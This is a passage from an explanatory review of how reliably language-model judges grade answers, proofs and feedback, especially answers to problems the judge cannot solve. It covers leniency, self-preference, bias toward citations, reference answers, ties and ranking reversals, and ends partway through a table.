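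That policy keeps the judge's true negative rate high but lowers its true positive rate. It may suit a developer who wants to avoid unsafe code. On a leaderboard, it would penalise a model for every correct answer that the model could not justify to a weaker judge.

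## Judging problems the judge cannot solve

The two sides make opposite predictions about problems that a judge gets wrong when it answers them itself. If checking takes much less skill than solving, the judge should still be able to tell right answers from wrong ones, but if it relies on its own answer, it should be unable to. Experiments since 2025 mostly support the second prediction, finding that judges grade much less accurately on problems they cannot solve, and sometimes hardly better than chance. However, relying on their own answer is only one source of error. Giving judges a correct reference answer usually restores most of the lost accuracy if the question has a single right answer.

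### Splitting the verdicts

To test the predictions, experimenters record which questions in a set the judge solves itself. The judge then grades other models' answers to the same questions, and the experimenters compare its grading accuracy on the questions it solved with its grading accuracy on the rest.

This comparison can be misleading, because questions that the judge solves tend to be easy for other models too, and the agreement rate depends on the share of answers that are correct. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects 60% of wrong ones, whether or not it solves the question. If 80% of answers are correct on the questions it solves, but only 20% on the questions it doesn't, its agreement rate is 84% on the solved questions and 66% on the unsolved ones. The F1 score, which combines the true positive rate with the share of accepted answers that are correct, falls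 further, from 0.90 to 0.51.

Many studies use Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by luck:

kappa = (agreement rate − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is how often the judge would match the ground truth if it accepted the same share of answers at random. Kappa is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect agreement. In the example it falls from 0.50 to 0.32, so the problem affects kappa too. It is safer to report the true positive and true negative rates separately, or to give the judge pairs of answers in which exactly one is correct.

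Lucky guesses put some questions the judge cannot solve in the solved group. On questions with four options, a judge that knows 60 answers out of 100 and guesses the other 40 will get about 70 right. About ten of those are lucky guesses, which makes the difference between the groups look smaller than it is. Careless slips on easy questions have a similar effect. Estimating a pass rate over many attempts, as Zhou and colleagues do, reduces both errors.

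A judge's accuracy on problems it cannot solve also depends on how obvious the errors in the wrong answers are. A judge can reject a negative length or an answer in the wrong units without solving the problem. If weak models wrote the answers, the judge may do well by catching blunders that a stronger model would not make.

### Questions graded by experts

In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) asked financial professionals to write 160 questions with worked answers, which took about an hour per question. One is about how a two-year lease on telephones affects a company's accounts. The researchers added 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues' chatbot benchmark. Six models answered all 200 questions, and three human annotations of each answer supplied the ground truth. Krumdick and colleagues dropped the 14% of answers on which the annotators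 reached no clear verdict.

Five of the six models then served as judges. In one test, they compared pairs of answers in which exactly one answer was correct. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and a choice that changed with the order counted as a tie. The table gives kappa.

| Judge | Solved questions, no reference | Unsolved questions, no reference | Unsolved questions, expert's reference |
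|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.92 |
| Phi 4 | 0.67 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.56 |

If a judge never called a tie, a kappa of 0.78 would mean that it picked the correct answer 89% of the time, and 0.30 would mean 65%. Phi 4 did no better than chance on questions it could not solve. Every pair contained one right answer and one wrong answer, so unequal shares of the two cannot explain these differences.

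The judges were also less accurate at grading single answers when they could not solve the question themselves. GPT-4o's kappa was 0.46 on questions it solved and 0.16 on those it did not, and Llama's was 0.61 and 0.13. These figures are harder to interpret, because when GPT-4o had an expert's reference, its kappa was higher on questions it could not solve (0.81) than on those it could (0.59). That difference probably has more to do with the mix of answers than with GPT-4o's skill.

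Each judge also graded its own answers, and it accepted wrong answers more often when it had written them. On a question the judge got wrong, one of the wrong answers is always its own, so this self-preference accounts for some of the drop.

GPT-4o was the strongest of the six models on the finance questions, solving 68%, while the next best, Phi 4, solved 52%. It was therefore mostly grading weaker models, but it still graded badly on questions it could not solve. Being stronger overall does not seem to prevent a judge from failing on the particular problems it cannot solve.

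### How closely solving and judging are linked

Models that are good at solving problems also tend to be good at judging them. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports that, across 11 judges, the correlation between solving accuracy and judging accuracy was 0.80 for maths, 0.71 for general knowledge and 0.90 for coding.

The study's design accounts for some of this correlation. Each pair included the judge's own answer, and Chen and colleagues counted only pairs in which exactly one answer was correct. A judge that always picked its own answer would therefore be right whenever it had solved the problem. Against an opponent that independently solved half the problems, such a judge would score 70% if it solved 70% of them and 40% if it solved 40%, without checking anything. Qwen2.5-72B, one of the strongest judges, behaved much like this on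 maths problems that it got wrong and the other model got right, preferring its own answer 86% of the time.

Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do Before You Judge*, had judges grade other models' answers instead. They tested 11 judges on 21 tasks, with answers from three models that were mostly weaker than the judges. On MMLU-Pro, the F1 score of Llama 3.1 405B was 0.89 on questions it had solved and 0.33 on the others. Lin and colleagues noticed that the mix of right and wrong answers was inflating this difference, so they also split the results by whether the graded answer was correct. Averaged over the 11 judges, their MMLU-Pro figures are:

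| | Questions the judge solved | Questions it did not solve |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted | 94% | 71% |
| Wrong answers rejected | 62% | 41% |

All 11 judges still did worse on unsolved questions by both measures. Youden's index fell from 0.56 to a little over 0.1, which is only slightly better than guessing.

Lin and colleagues nevertheless conclude that judging ability is largely independent of solving ability. They measured the correlation between whether a judge solved a question and whether it graded an answer to that question correctly, controlling for whether the answer was correct. The correlation was below 0.3 in 25 of the 33 combinations of judge and dataset that they report in detail, and never above 0.5.

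That conclusion goes too far, because two yes-or-no outcomes can have a low correlation even when one has a large effect on the other. Suppose a judge solves half the questions and gives the right verdict on 80% of those, but guesses on the rest and is right on 50%. The correlation between solving a question and judging it correctly is only 0.31, even though the judge is useless on the questions it cannot solve. The weak correlations do show that solving a question does not guarantee a right verdict.

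The rates on questions the judge cannot solve matter most for strong models, because strong models differ on those questions. Suppose a judge solves 60 of 100 questions and two models solve all of those. One model solves 10 more and the other solves 30 more. At the average MMLU-Pro rates, the judge accepts 71% of the correct answers to the remaining 40 questions and 59% of the wrong ones. It accepts about 25 of those answers from the worse model and 27 from the better one, so a true lead of 20 points shrinks to about 2.

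### Failing to check what the judge can solve

Judges can also fail on problems well within their ability. In a 2023 test, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 compare two weak models' answers to ten maths questions, in both orders. GPT-4 called a wrong answer correct in 14 of the 20 trials. Some of these failures were on elementary problems that GPT-4 solved when given them separately.

Telling GPT-4 to work out its own solution before grading cut the failures to 6 in 20, but GPT-4 still often repeated the mistake in the answer it was grading. The failures fell to 3 when GPT-4 first solved the problem without seeing the answers and then received its own solution as a reference. The test was tiny and the model is long obsolete, but the result shows that a judge able to solve a problem can still follow a faulty solution.

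Newer models also seem to have this weakness. In *Can LLMs Judge Better Than They Generate?*, Bandyopadhyay (2026) had two models answer questions using passages that contained all the information they needed, and then had each model judge its own answers. On three of the four reading benchmarks, the models answered more accurately than they judged. The exception was MuSiQue, where the questions require combining several facts.

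This result is surprisingly poor, because a model that accepted all its own answers would be as accurate at judging as it was at answering. To do worse, it must reject more correct answers than incorrect ones. Bandyopadhyay traced the problem to attention, the mechanism that determines how much each part of a text affects a model's output. The models attended to the passage three to five times less when judging than when answering, and hardly attended to the proposed answer.

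*SELF-[IN]CORRECT* likewise found that models were not reliably better at choosing among their own answers than at answering in the first place. In both studies, models judged themselves, which is harder in one respect, because a misunderstanding that caused an error may also hide it, and a different model might catch it. But neither result supports the general claim that checking is easier than answering for language models.

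*Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* found signals of quality inside small models, so some of the failure may come from how models turn what they have read into a verdict. Better prompts or training could reduce that part.

### The judge's belief as a hidden answer key

The case against weaker judges assumes that a judge without a reference answer uses its own belief as a hidden answer key.

Kumar and colleagues found possible evidence of this in a test on HaluEval, a dataset that pairs correct answers with false ones. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did better when it saw only the answer than when it also saw the question, although they had expected it to do worse. Its balanced accuracy (the average of the shares of right and wrong answers it classified correctly) was 0.145 higher. It marked 54% of correct answers as wrong when it saw the question and the answer, but only 20% when it saw the answer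 alone, close to the 15% it marked as wrong when it also had the relevant facts.

Kumar and colleagues suggest that the question prompted the judge to come up with its own answer, which it then used as an answer key. Because the prompts also differed in wording, the researchers could not isolate the cause.

In other experiments, the judge writes out its own answer and uses it as the reference. In Lin and colleagues' tests, this raised the correlation between solving a question and judging it correctly by about 0.35 on average, to above 0.5 in 22 of the 33 combinations. On MMLU-Pro, the method improved grading only for judges that solved more than half the questions themselves. Lin and colleagues expect this threshold to vary between datasets.

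Krumdick and colleagues found the same trade-off when judges compared pairs of answers. When GPT-4o used its own answer as the reference, its kappa rose from 0.78 to 0.86 on questions it could solve and fell from 0.30 to 0.16 on those it could not. So the technique that improved GPT-4's judging of easy maths in 2023 makes judging worse on problems the judge cannot solve.

Judges without an answer key do not usually follow their own answer strictly. In Lin and colleagues' standard set-up, judges accepted 71% of correct answers to MMLU-Pro questions that they had got wrong themselves. A judge that rejected every answer different from its own would have accepted almost none of these, unless it happened to get the question right on a second attempt. The judges also accepted 59% of wrong answers to the same questions, so their main fault was leniency.

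*LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer* (Chalamalasetti and Vajjala, 2026) reports similar leniency in tests covering three languages. A judge that cannot follow the substance of an answer may rely on its style instead. In maths tests with eight judges, *From Calculation to Adjudication* (2024) found that judges tended to favour the generally better model even when its answer was wrong. Simple features of the language, such as sequences of nouns and verbs, were enough to predict 70% of the judges' decisions.

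Leniency raises a judge's scores, while sticking to a wrong answer lowers them. Either fault may have the larger effect, depending on the prompt, the task and the judge, so a tester needs some ground truth to correct the scores.

### Questions that nobody can answer from memory

The evaluated model may also have information that the judge lacks. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (Han, Zhou and Yuan, 2026) studied this case with 755 questions about perovskite solar cells. The correct answers were quantities such as the median efficiency of a group of devices or the number of papers that met some condition, and a program computed them from 45,441 device records.

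Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, answered every question six times: once from memory, four times using different methods of searching the literature, and once using a search plus direct queries to the database. Only 20.4% of its 4,530 answers were correct. Three judges then graded the answers with no help, with the material the answering system had retrieved, or with the correct answer.

| Judge | Help | Kappa | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected |
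|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | None | 0.557 | 11.1% | 30.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Retrieved material | 0.576 | 8.9% | 33.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Correct answer | 0.982 | 0.1% | 2.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | None | 0.087 | 45.7% | 41.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | Retrieved material | 0.226 | 30.1% | 40.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | Correct answer | 0.673 | 10.3% | 16.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 0.112 | 58.0% | 22.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | Retrieved material | 0.248 | 25.6% | 44.5% |
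| Qwen3-8B | Correct answer | 0.621 | 17.0% | 7.3% |

Qwen3-14B answered only 4.2% of the questions correctly from memory, so as an unaided judge it was grading answers to questions it could almost never solve. It accepted 59% of correct answers and 46% of wrong ones. Both Qwen judges gave their highest marks to answers produced from memory, which were by far the worst.

Claude Opus 5.5 did much better, although it had no way to compute the statistics either. Its agreement rate without help was 85%, but rejecting every answer would have scored almost 80%. Its kappa of 0.557 is more informative and clearly better than chance. A strong judge can evidently reject many wrong answers without knowing the right one.

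But that ability was uneven. Claude accepted only 6% to 11% of the wrong answers from the text-only set-ups, but 47% of those from database queries. The database set-up was the most accurate of the six, at 52.6%, and its mistakes were evidently harder to spot. On questions about trends over time and comparisons between materials, Claude's verdicts were close to chance, with a kappa of at most 0.09. This suggests that Claude was mostly judging plausibility, which doesn't work when the evaluated model's errors are plausible.

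Asking the same judge repeatedly would not have averaged these errors away. When Han and colleagues had 300 answers graded again without help, fewer than 3% of the verdicts changed.

The experiment does not separate a judge's lack of skill from its lack of information. Even a capable judge cannot calculate a median from records it has not seen. But judges that see only the final answer will often lack information in practice too, because the models they evaluate increasingly use search tools and databases.

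Showing the judge some evidence is not enough if that evidence does not settle the question. The retrieved material barely improved Claude's kappa. It contained at most eight passages, which could not reveal a statistic based on hundreds of papers. For answers from the database, Claude also saw the queries and their results. It could then spot faults such as a query that calculated a mean instead of the requested median, and the share of wrong database answers it accepted fell from 47% to 26%. When Claude had the correct answer, the share was 0.8%.

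### When a reference answer helps

A correct reference works best when a question has one right answer, because the judge then only has to check whether two answers match. The table shows results from three studies. Guessing gives a balanced accuracy of 0.5 and a kappa of 0.

| Judge and task | Measure | No reference | Correct reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, single answers to questions it could not solve | Kappa | 0.16 | 0.81 |
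| Qwen 2.5 7B, single answers to questions it could not solve | Kappa | 0.08 | 0.56 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, solar-cell statistics | Kappa | 0.56 | 0.98 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, short factual answers | Balanced accuracy | 0.65 | 0.92 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, sentences in news summaries | Balanced accuracy | 0.57 | 0.55 |

A reference can matter more than the choice of judge. Krumdick and colleagues found that the small Qwen 2.5 7B could grade better with expert references than GPT-4o did without them. But in the solar-cell study, the two Qwen3 judges still made far more errors than Claude when given the same correct answers, and a weak enough judge can get rankings wrong even with a reference.

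The reference also has to be right. Krumdick and colleagues tested all five judges with different kinds of reference on the questions that GPT-4o had solved. Kappa was 0.69 with the experts' answers and 0.61 with GPT-4o's answers, which humans had confirmed were correct. It was 0.46 with no reference and 0.50 with a reference from another question. When the reference was an expert's answer edited to contain a mistake, kappa fell to 0.21. An irrelevant reference did no overall harm, but a plausible wrong one led the judges to reject correct answers. In a few cases a judge overruled the wrong reference, which it can do only if it knows enough to recognize the mistake.

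Krumdick and colleagues reviewed 40 of the references that GPT-4 wrote for the maths and reasoning questions in MT-Bench, and found that 15 had a wrong answer or invalid reasoning. They recommend that people at least verify any reference a model writes. Verifying a reference takes less work than writing one from scratch, and the results with GPT-4o's confirmed answers suggest that it loses little accuracy.

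Even a correct reference may not help if many answers would be acceptable. Kumar and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash look for factual errors in summaries of news articles. Its balanced accuracy was 0.565 when it saw only the summary it was judging, and 0.552 when it also had a good human-written summary as a reference. With the original article instead, it reached 0.769. Adding the human summary to the article lowered that to 0.618, and the share of correct sentences that the judge marked as wrong rose from 31% to 70%.

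Kumar and colleagues think the judge treated facts missing from the reference as errors, although a summary can reasonably include facts that the reference leaves out. They tested only one judge on one set of summaries, but the explanation would apply equally to essays and reports. For such tasks the judge needs the source material or a list of requirements, because one good example does not show what else would be acceptable.

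On hard questions with a single answer, the difficulty is getting a reference answer that someone is confident is correct. If the evaluated model is stronger than the available experts, they may be unable to provide one. The judge's own answer is no substitute, since it is likely to be wrong on the questions where the judge needs a reference.

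## Subtle errors and close comparisons

A stronger model makes fewer mistakes, but they are usually harder for a judge to catch. In the most thorough experiment on this, one judge rejected 68% of a small model's wrong maths answers but only 17% of a stronger model's. Comparing two strong models is also difficult, because the closer two answers are in quality, the more often an irrelevant feature, such as a list of sources, decides the judge's verdict.

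### Fifteen judges and fifteen evaluated models

Zhou and colleagues compared strong and weak models' mistakes on the same problems. They used GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. Each model answered 2,347 maths problems, 1,196 knowledge questions and 901 questions that required reasoning about a text. Each also judged answers from all 15 models without seeing a reference answer.

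To measure true negative rates, the researchers kept only problems that every model got wrong at least once in its sampled attempts. They drew one wrong answer per model for each problem, so every judge graded the same number of mistakes from each model on the same problems. They measured true positive rates the same way, using correct answers.

The true positive rate was mostly above 0.7 and approached 1 as the evaluated model improved. The true negative rate fell sharply. With Qwen2.5-72B as the judge, it dropped from 0.68 on wrong maths answers by Llama 3.1 8B to 0.17 on those by Qwen3-32B. The pattern held in all three subject areas and for nearly all judges. It also held with two other prompts, with a 235-billion-parameter judge, and with judges that reasoned at length before judging.

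A stronger model makes fewer mistakes, but its score can be inflated as much as a weaker model's if the judge's true negative rate is lower for the stronger model. Suppose a weaker model gets 50% of its answers wrong and the judge accepts 32% of those, which adds 16 points to the model's score. A stronger model gets only 20% wrong, but the judge accepts 83% of those, which adds about 17 points. If the judge had accepted only 32% of the stronger model's wrong answers, they would have added about 6 points.

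Zhou and colleagues think strong models' errors are harder to catch because fewer are obvious. They had GPT-4.1-mini check 98,782 wrong answers for contradictions, basic arithmetic or factual mistakes, and missing final answers. The better the model, the fewer of its wrong answers had these faults.

One problem that shows the difference asks for the probability that the sum is even when two people each pick a number at random from the first six primes. The sum is even if both pick 2 or both pick an odd prime, so the answer is 1/36 + 25/36 = 13/18. Llama 3.1 8B listed these cases correctly, but then also counted the case with an odd sum and got a probability of 1. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, identified the contradiction, rejected the answer and worked out 13/18 itself. GPT-4o left out the case where both people pick 2, but its solution was otherwise consistent and gave 25/36. Qwen2.5-72B accepted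 this answer and repeated the claim that both numbers had to be odd, although it had solved the problem correctly when grading Llama's answer.

Wrong answer keys could explain part of the trend. If a key is wrong, a strong model is more likely to give the correct answer, which the experiment would count as a mistake the judge failed to catch. But for wrong keys to explain the whole fall from 0.68 to 0.17, about three quarters of Qwen3-32B's supposed mistakes would have to be correct answers, which seems unlikely. Judges also tend to favour the generally better model even when it is wrong, which may contribute to the trend.

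### When a stronger judge helps

Averaged over all problems, judges that solved more problems also graded more accurately, but this relationship depended on problem difficulty, which Zhou and colleagues measured by the 15 models' average pass rate. On problems with a pass rate of 40% to 50%, grading accuracy rose almost linearly with solving accuracy. On maths problems with a pass rate of 20% to 30%, Qwen3-32B solved about 60% and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, yet both had a balanced accuracy of about 0.7. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly all of the easiest problems, but their balanced accuracies differed by about 0.1.

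Hard problems mainly made judges reject more correct answers. In the hard group, 39.1% of GPT-4o's wrongful rejections contained a mistake in its own solution. In one, the correct answer was 1/3, but GPT-4o got 1/5 and rejected the answer for not matching. This is more direct evidence that judges grade against their own answers. On questions with three options, a judge that always graded against a wrong answer of its own would reject every correct answer and about half of the wrong ones, for a balanced accuracy of 0.25. Some judges scored below chance on the hardest reasoning questions.

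The researchers also used judges as filters. A model answered each problem 64 times, the judge rejected some of the answers, and the researchers measured how much more accurate the remaining ones were. GPT-4o was a better filter than Qwen2.5-7B on problems of medium difficulty, but its advantage shrank on very easy and very hard problems, and when the evaluated model was strong. In those cases, the small judge matched the large one because neither raised accuracy by more than about 10 points, so the result is a poor argument for using a weaker judge.

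Filtering helped weaker models more because their errors were easier to catch. On one group of maths problems, Gemma 2 9B was 10.3 points behind Gemma 2 27B before GPT-4o filtered their answers, and 2.5 points behind afterwards.

### Proofs graded by experts

Mathematical proofs are a good test of whether newer judges can catch subtle errors, because a proof can reach the right conclusion through an invalid step. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 888 model-written proofs at undergraduate and doctoral level. Experts identified the errors in each proof and decided whether they were fatal or easy to repair. The table shows six of the 11 judges.

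| Judge | Undergraduate problems it could prove | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Invalid proofs rejected for sound reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 64.5% | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59.0% | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0% | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.5% | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% |
| Intern-S2-Preview-35B | 27.0% | 95.2% | 38.7% | 30.7% |
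| gpt-oss-120b | 20.5% | 95.2% | 38.7% | 32.0% |

These proofs were harder to grade than usual because the researchers had a model check each candidate proof several times and kept the plausible ones on which its verdicts varied. They also pooled proofs from several models, so the results show that subtle errors are hard to catch, but not whether catching them gets harder as the evaluated model improves.

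On 31 doctoral-level problems, the judges that could prove more also tended to reject more invalid proofs (rank correlation 0.784). But they tended to accept fewer valid proofs too, and the correlation between proving ability and overall grading score was only 0.214. In the full set, GPT-5.5 rejected 95 valid proofs, 94 of them because it was too strict, for example by objecting when a proof skipped steps that mathematicians conventionally leave out.

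A model that rarely makes a certain kind of error can still fail to spot it. Structural errors, such as an incomplete argument, accounted for only 2% of GPT-5.5's own failed proofs but 22% of the invalid proofs it accepted.

In *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026), experts spent more than 1,000 hours grading over 1,300 university-level proofs by five models. Seven AI judges then graded the same proofs. They passed between 38.0% (GPT-5.2 Pro) and 74.8% (Llama 4 Maverick) of the flawed ones. DeepSeek-V3's overall pass rate was closest to the experts', at 72.2% against 67.7%, partly because its errors offset each other. It passed 39.6% of flawed proofs, which raised its pass rate by about 13 percentage points, and failed 12.3% of good ones, which lowered it by about 8.

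The direction of the bias also varied by field. In combinatorics, Llama 4 Maverick gave scores 0.36 too high on a scale from 0 to 1. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 gave scores about 0.15 too low, probably because they penalised standard steps that experts accepted. With a stricter marking scheme, GPT-5.2 Pro's correlation with the experts' scores fell slightly, from 0.69 to 0.67.

*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) gives a more optimistic view of small judges. On olympiad-level proofs, average balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The small judges accepted flawed proofs 13.3 percentage points more often than the large ones, but the two groups rejected sound proofs at nearly the same rate.

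The small judges could often find the errors if prompted differently. In some cases gpt-oss-120b repeated a proof's invalid step as if it were correct, and in others it filled a gap with its own argument and then credited the proof. One prompt made use of this gap-filling by telling the judge to repair the proof, then reject it if the repair was substantial. With twelve such prompts together, the judge found the error in 137 of 140 flawed proofs, compared with 108 for the strictest single prompt.

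Those prompts also caused many sound proofs to be rejected, so Naik and colleagues wrote a second set and accepted a proof if at least 8 of 12 verdicts were favourable. This raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy on one dataset from 75.5% to 85.2%, higher than that of the large judges. The comparison favours the small judge because the large ones had only one prompt each, but the result still suggests that much of a small judge's weakness comes from how it checks proofs.

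Kong and colleagues provide even stronger evidence that weaker models can judge well. Before they trained it as a judge, Intern-S2-Preview-35B could prove less than half as many undergraduate problems as GPT-5.5. They trained it on about 2,000 proofs annotated by experts and 1,200 repaired ones. They also had it check each proof eight times and accept only if all eight verdicts were favourable. On 94 held-out proofs, it accepted 79.4% of valid proofs and rejected 85.0% of invalid ones, while GPT-5.5 accepted 63.2% and rejected 80.0%. The researchers claim only that the judge generalizes to unseen proofs, so it may do less well on new kinds of problem. The method also requires experts who can grade the training proofs.

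Most judges err towards leniency, but some are too strict. In *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small models, 60% to 65% of the errors made by the three best judges came from accepting wrong answers. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) cites a specialised maths judge that accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), DeepSeek-V3 rejected all 247 sound proofs it was given, each time for an error that did not exist.

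### High agreement, few errors caught

When most answers are correct, a lenient judge can look accurate while catching very few errors. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Beyond Consensus*, using 366 faulty Python programs written by high-school students. Fourteen models wrote feedback on the programs, and the same 14 then judged the feedback. Experts checked the feedback from six of the models and found about 7.5% of it invalid, because it made a wrong suggestion or referred to code that was not in the program.

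Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected the most invalid feedback, 53.5%, but accepted the least valid feedback, 83.8%. Its Youden's index was 0.37, compared with 0.21 for a judge with rates of 96% and 25%, so it was better than most at telling valid feedback from invalid.

Suppose a judge with rates of 96% and 25% grades 1,000 answers, of which 950 are right. The expected verdicts are:

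| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 950 right answers | 912 | 38 |
| 50 wrong answers | 37.5 | 12.5 |

The judge's verdicts are correct for 92.5% of the answers, but it catches only about 12 of the 50 errors. Accepting every answer would have been correct 95% of the time. About three quarters of the answers the judge rejects are correct. With these rates, a judge does better than accepting everything only if the evaluated model is right less than about 86% of the time. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, the Singapore team's summary, describes such a judge as "essentially rubber-stamping everything".

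In this example, the judge accepts 95% of the answers. That happens to equal the model's true score, so checking it against the true score would not reveal the problem. The problem would show up in comparisons between models, where a true difference of 35 points would appear as 7.

The rejections can still be useful for human review. A reviewer who read the 50 or so rejected answers would find about 12 errors, compared with two or three in 50 answers chosen at random.

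### Checking more than once

Adding judges helped only a little in the Singapore study, because 26% of the invalid feedback got past all 14 judges. A majority vote rejected 19.2% of the invalid feedback. Rejecting feedback whenever at least four judges objected raised this to 30.9% and accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback.

Jain and colleagues got more accurate overall scores by estimating each judge's error rates from models that experts had checked, then correcting for those errors. With five such models, the largest error in a new model's estimated score was 1.2 percentage points. The method assumes a judge's error rates are the same for every evaluated model, which Zhou and colleagues' results contradict. It may have worked here because five of the six models that experts checked were about equally good, with 92.8% to 95.4% of their feedback valid, and it could be less accurate for a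 much stronger model.

*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) shows mathematically why repeating a check with the same judge has diminishing returns. Some wrong answers are more likely than others to fool the judge, and these tend to survive the first check. If a wrong answer's chance of being accepted is α, its chance of surviving k checks is αᵏ. The share of all wrong answers that survive is the average of αᵏ, which is larger than the kth power of the average α.

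In Han's example, half the answers are initially wrong, the judge accepts 30% of wrong answers on average, and its verdicts on the same wrong answer have a correlation of 0.3. If the checks were independent, 0.24% of the answers that passed five of them would be wrong. With the correlation, the figure is 4.7%. No number of checks will remove errors that the judge can never catch. If the Singapore study's 26% applied to the example of 1,000 answers, no judge would detect 13 of the 50 errors.

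Han recommends a different kind of check, such as a judge from another model family or one with access to other evidence. Using another model family may not be enough, since *Checking the Checkers* cites a finding that nine leading judges provided only about as much information as two independent ones.

### When both answers are good

Comparing two answers is harder when they are close in quality, because the judge's other preferences can outweigh the small difference between them. Suppose a judge adds 1 point for citing sources, whether or not they improve the answer. An answer without citations still beats one with them if it is 5 points better, but loses if it is only half a point better. A weaker judge can make this mistake even when the difference in quality is large. If it detects only a tenth of the true difference, the 5-point lead counts for half a point and the better answer loses.

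Some of these preferences are easy to cancel. For example, a preference for answers in a certain position affects both models equally if the judge sees every pair in both orders. But swapping the order doesn't cancel a preference for citations or a certain writing style if one model uses them more than the other.

Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, measured the effect of citations on judges' choices. They took answers to questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several documents, and added source labels and similar features to one of two copies of each answer without changing the substance. The judges could choose either copy or call a tie. GPT-5.5 chose the copy with citations 85.8% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 50.9% and DeepSeek V4-Flash 47.2%. Length alone did not explain the preference, and source labels had one of the strongest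 effects.

When one answer was right and the other wrong, the judges still chose the right one at least 93% of the time. A judge can therefore do well on a benchmark such as JudgeBench, which pairs a correct answer with an incorrect one, but be unreliable when both answers are good.

### What ties do

Allowing ties lets a judge avoid choosing on irrelevant grounds. Suppose models A and B give equally good answers to 900 of 1,000 prompts, and A's answer is better on the other 100. A judge that must choose recognises all 100 better answers but picks B on 80% of the equal pairs because B cites more sources. A wins only 280 prompts and appears much worse. If the judge instead ties all the equal pairs, and each tie counts as half a win, A scores 55%, which is correct. If it also ties 40 of the 100 pairs in which A is better, A's score falls to 53%. A still ranks first, but its lead is smaller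 and harder to distinguish from chance.

Zhao and colleagues found that judges told to ignore citations often called too many ties. They built 100 pairs of correct answers. In each pair, one answer had citations but left out or weakened a necessary step in the evidence. Two human annotators both preferred the complete answer in 91 pairs. When told to put correctness first, Claude called ties in 28.5% of its comparisons and DeepSeek in 21.0%. With the strictest prompt, which required ties in some cases, GPT-5.5 chose the better answer only 2% of the time. The judges almost never preferred the worse answer, so the strictest prompt would have passed a test that measured only bias towards citations.

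A two-step procedure avoided most of these ties. The judge first removed the citations and recorded each answer's conclusion, the completeness of its evidence and any missing support, then compared the two records. All five judges tested this way chose the better answer at least 96.5% of the time. The procedure cost five to six times as much as a single comparison. Much of the judging may have happened in the first step, since the judge listed the missing support there.

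### True ties and differences the judge misses

A tie can mean that the answers are equally good or that the judge cannot see the difference. To tell which, Zhao and colleagues compared the judges' ties with those of human annotators. In another set of 100 pairs, one answer was only slightly more specific, and at least one annotator called a tie in 96 of them. The judges also tied nearly all of these, which seems reasonable. In the set with missing evidence, Claude tied 42 of the 100 pairs in at least some comparisons, but humans had called a tie in only about 12% of those 42.

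*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar check for judges of software engineering work. The method is to group items by how much human raters agree, then compare the judge with a human rater left out of the panel. If the judge does about as well as that person on disputed items, its uncertainty there is probably justified. If it does worse on items where people agree, it is probably missing something that people can see.

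Checking where judges disagree is an easier but less reliable way to spot close cases. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026), pairs of judges disagreed on 10% to 22% of 300 conversations, and the disagreements were mostly over ambiguous ones. But judges often miss the same errors, so their agreement on a tie does not show that the answers are equal.

A tester can also plant a known flaw in one of two identical answers and see whether the judge still calls a tie. If so, the judge's other ties deserve little trust. Passing the test is weaker evidence that the judge is reliable, because planted flaws may be easier to spot than a strong model's own mistakes. Han therefore argues that testers should measure a judge on errors the evaluated model actually made.

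## Rankings made by a weaker judge

Most people read a leaderboard for its order, and a judge can get the order right even when its scores are wrong, for example when it scores every model too low by the same amount. Dorner and colleagues prove that, given enough questions, a ranking is correct if the judge's bias on each model is less than half the smallest true difference between any two models' scores.

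In experiments, weaker judges have mostly ranked models correctly when the models differed widely in ability. Near the top of a leaderboard, where models are close in ability and may all be better than the judge, the ranking can depend on which judge the tester picks, and under certain conditions it is the exact reverse of the correct one.

### How a ranking turns upside down

An example with ten yes-or-no questions illustrates the reversal that Dorner and colleagues prove. The judge marks each answer by whether it matches its own, and it is right on six questions. Model A is right on those six and one more, and model B is right on those six and three more.

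| Questions | Judge's own answer | Model A | Model B | Judge accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | Right | Right | Right | Both |
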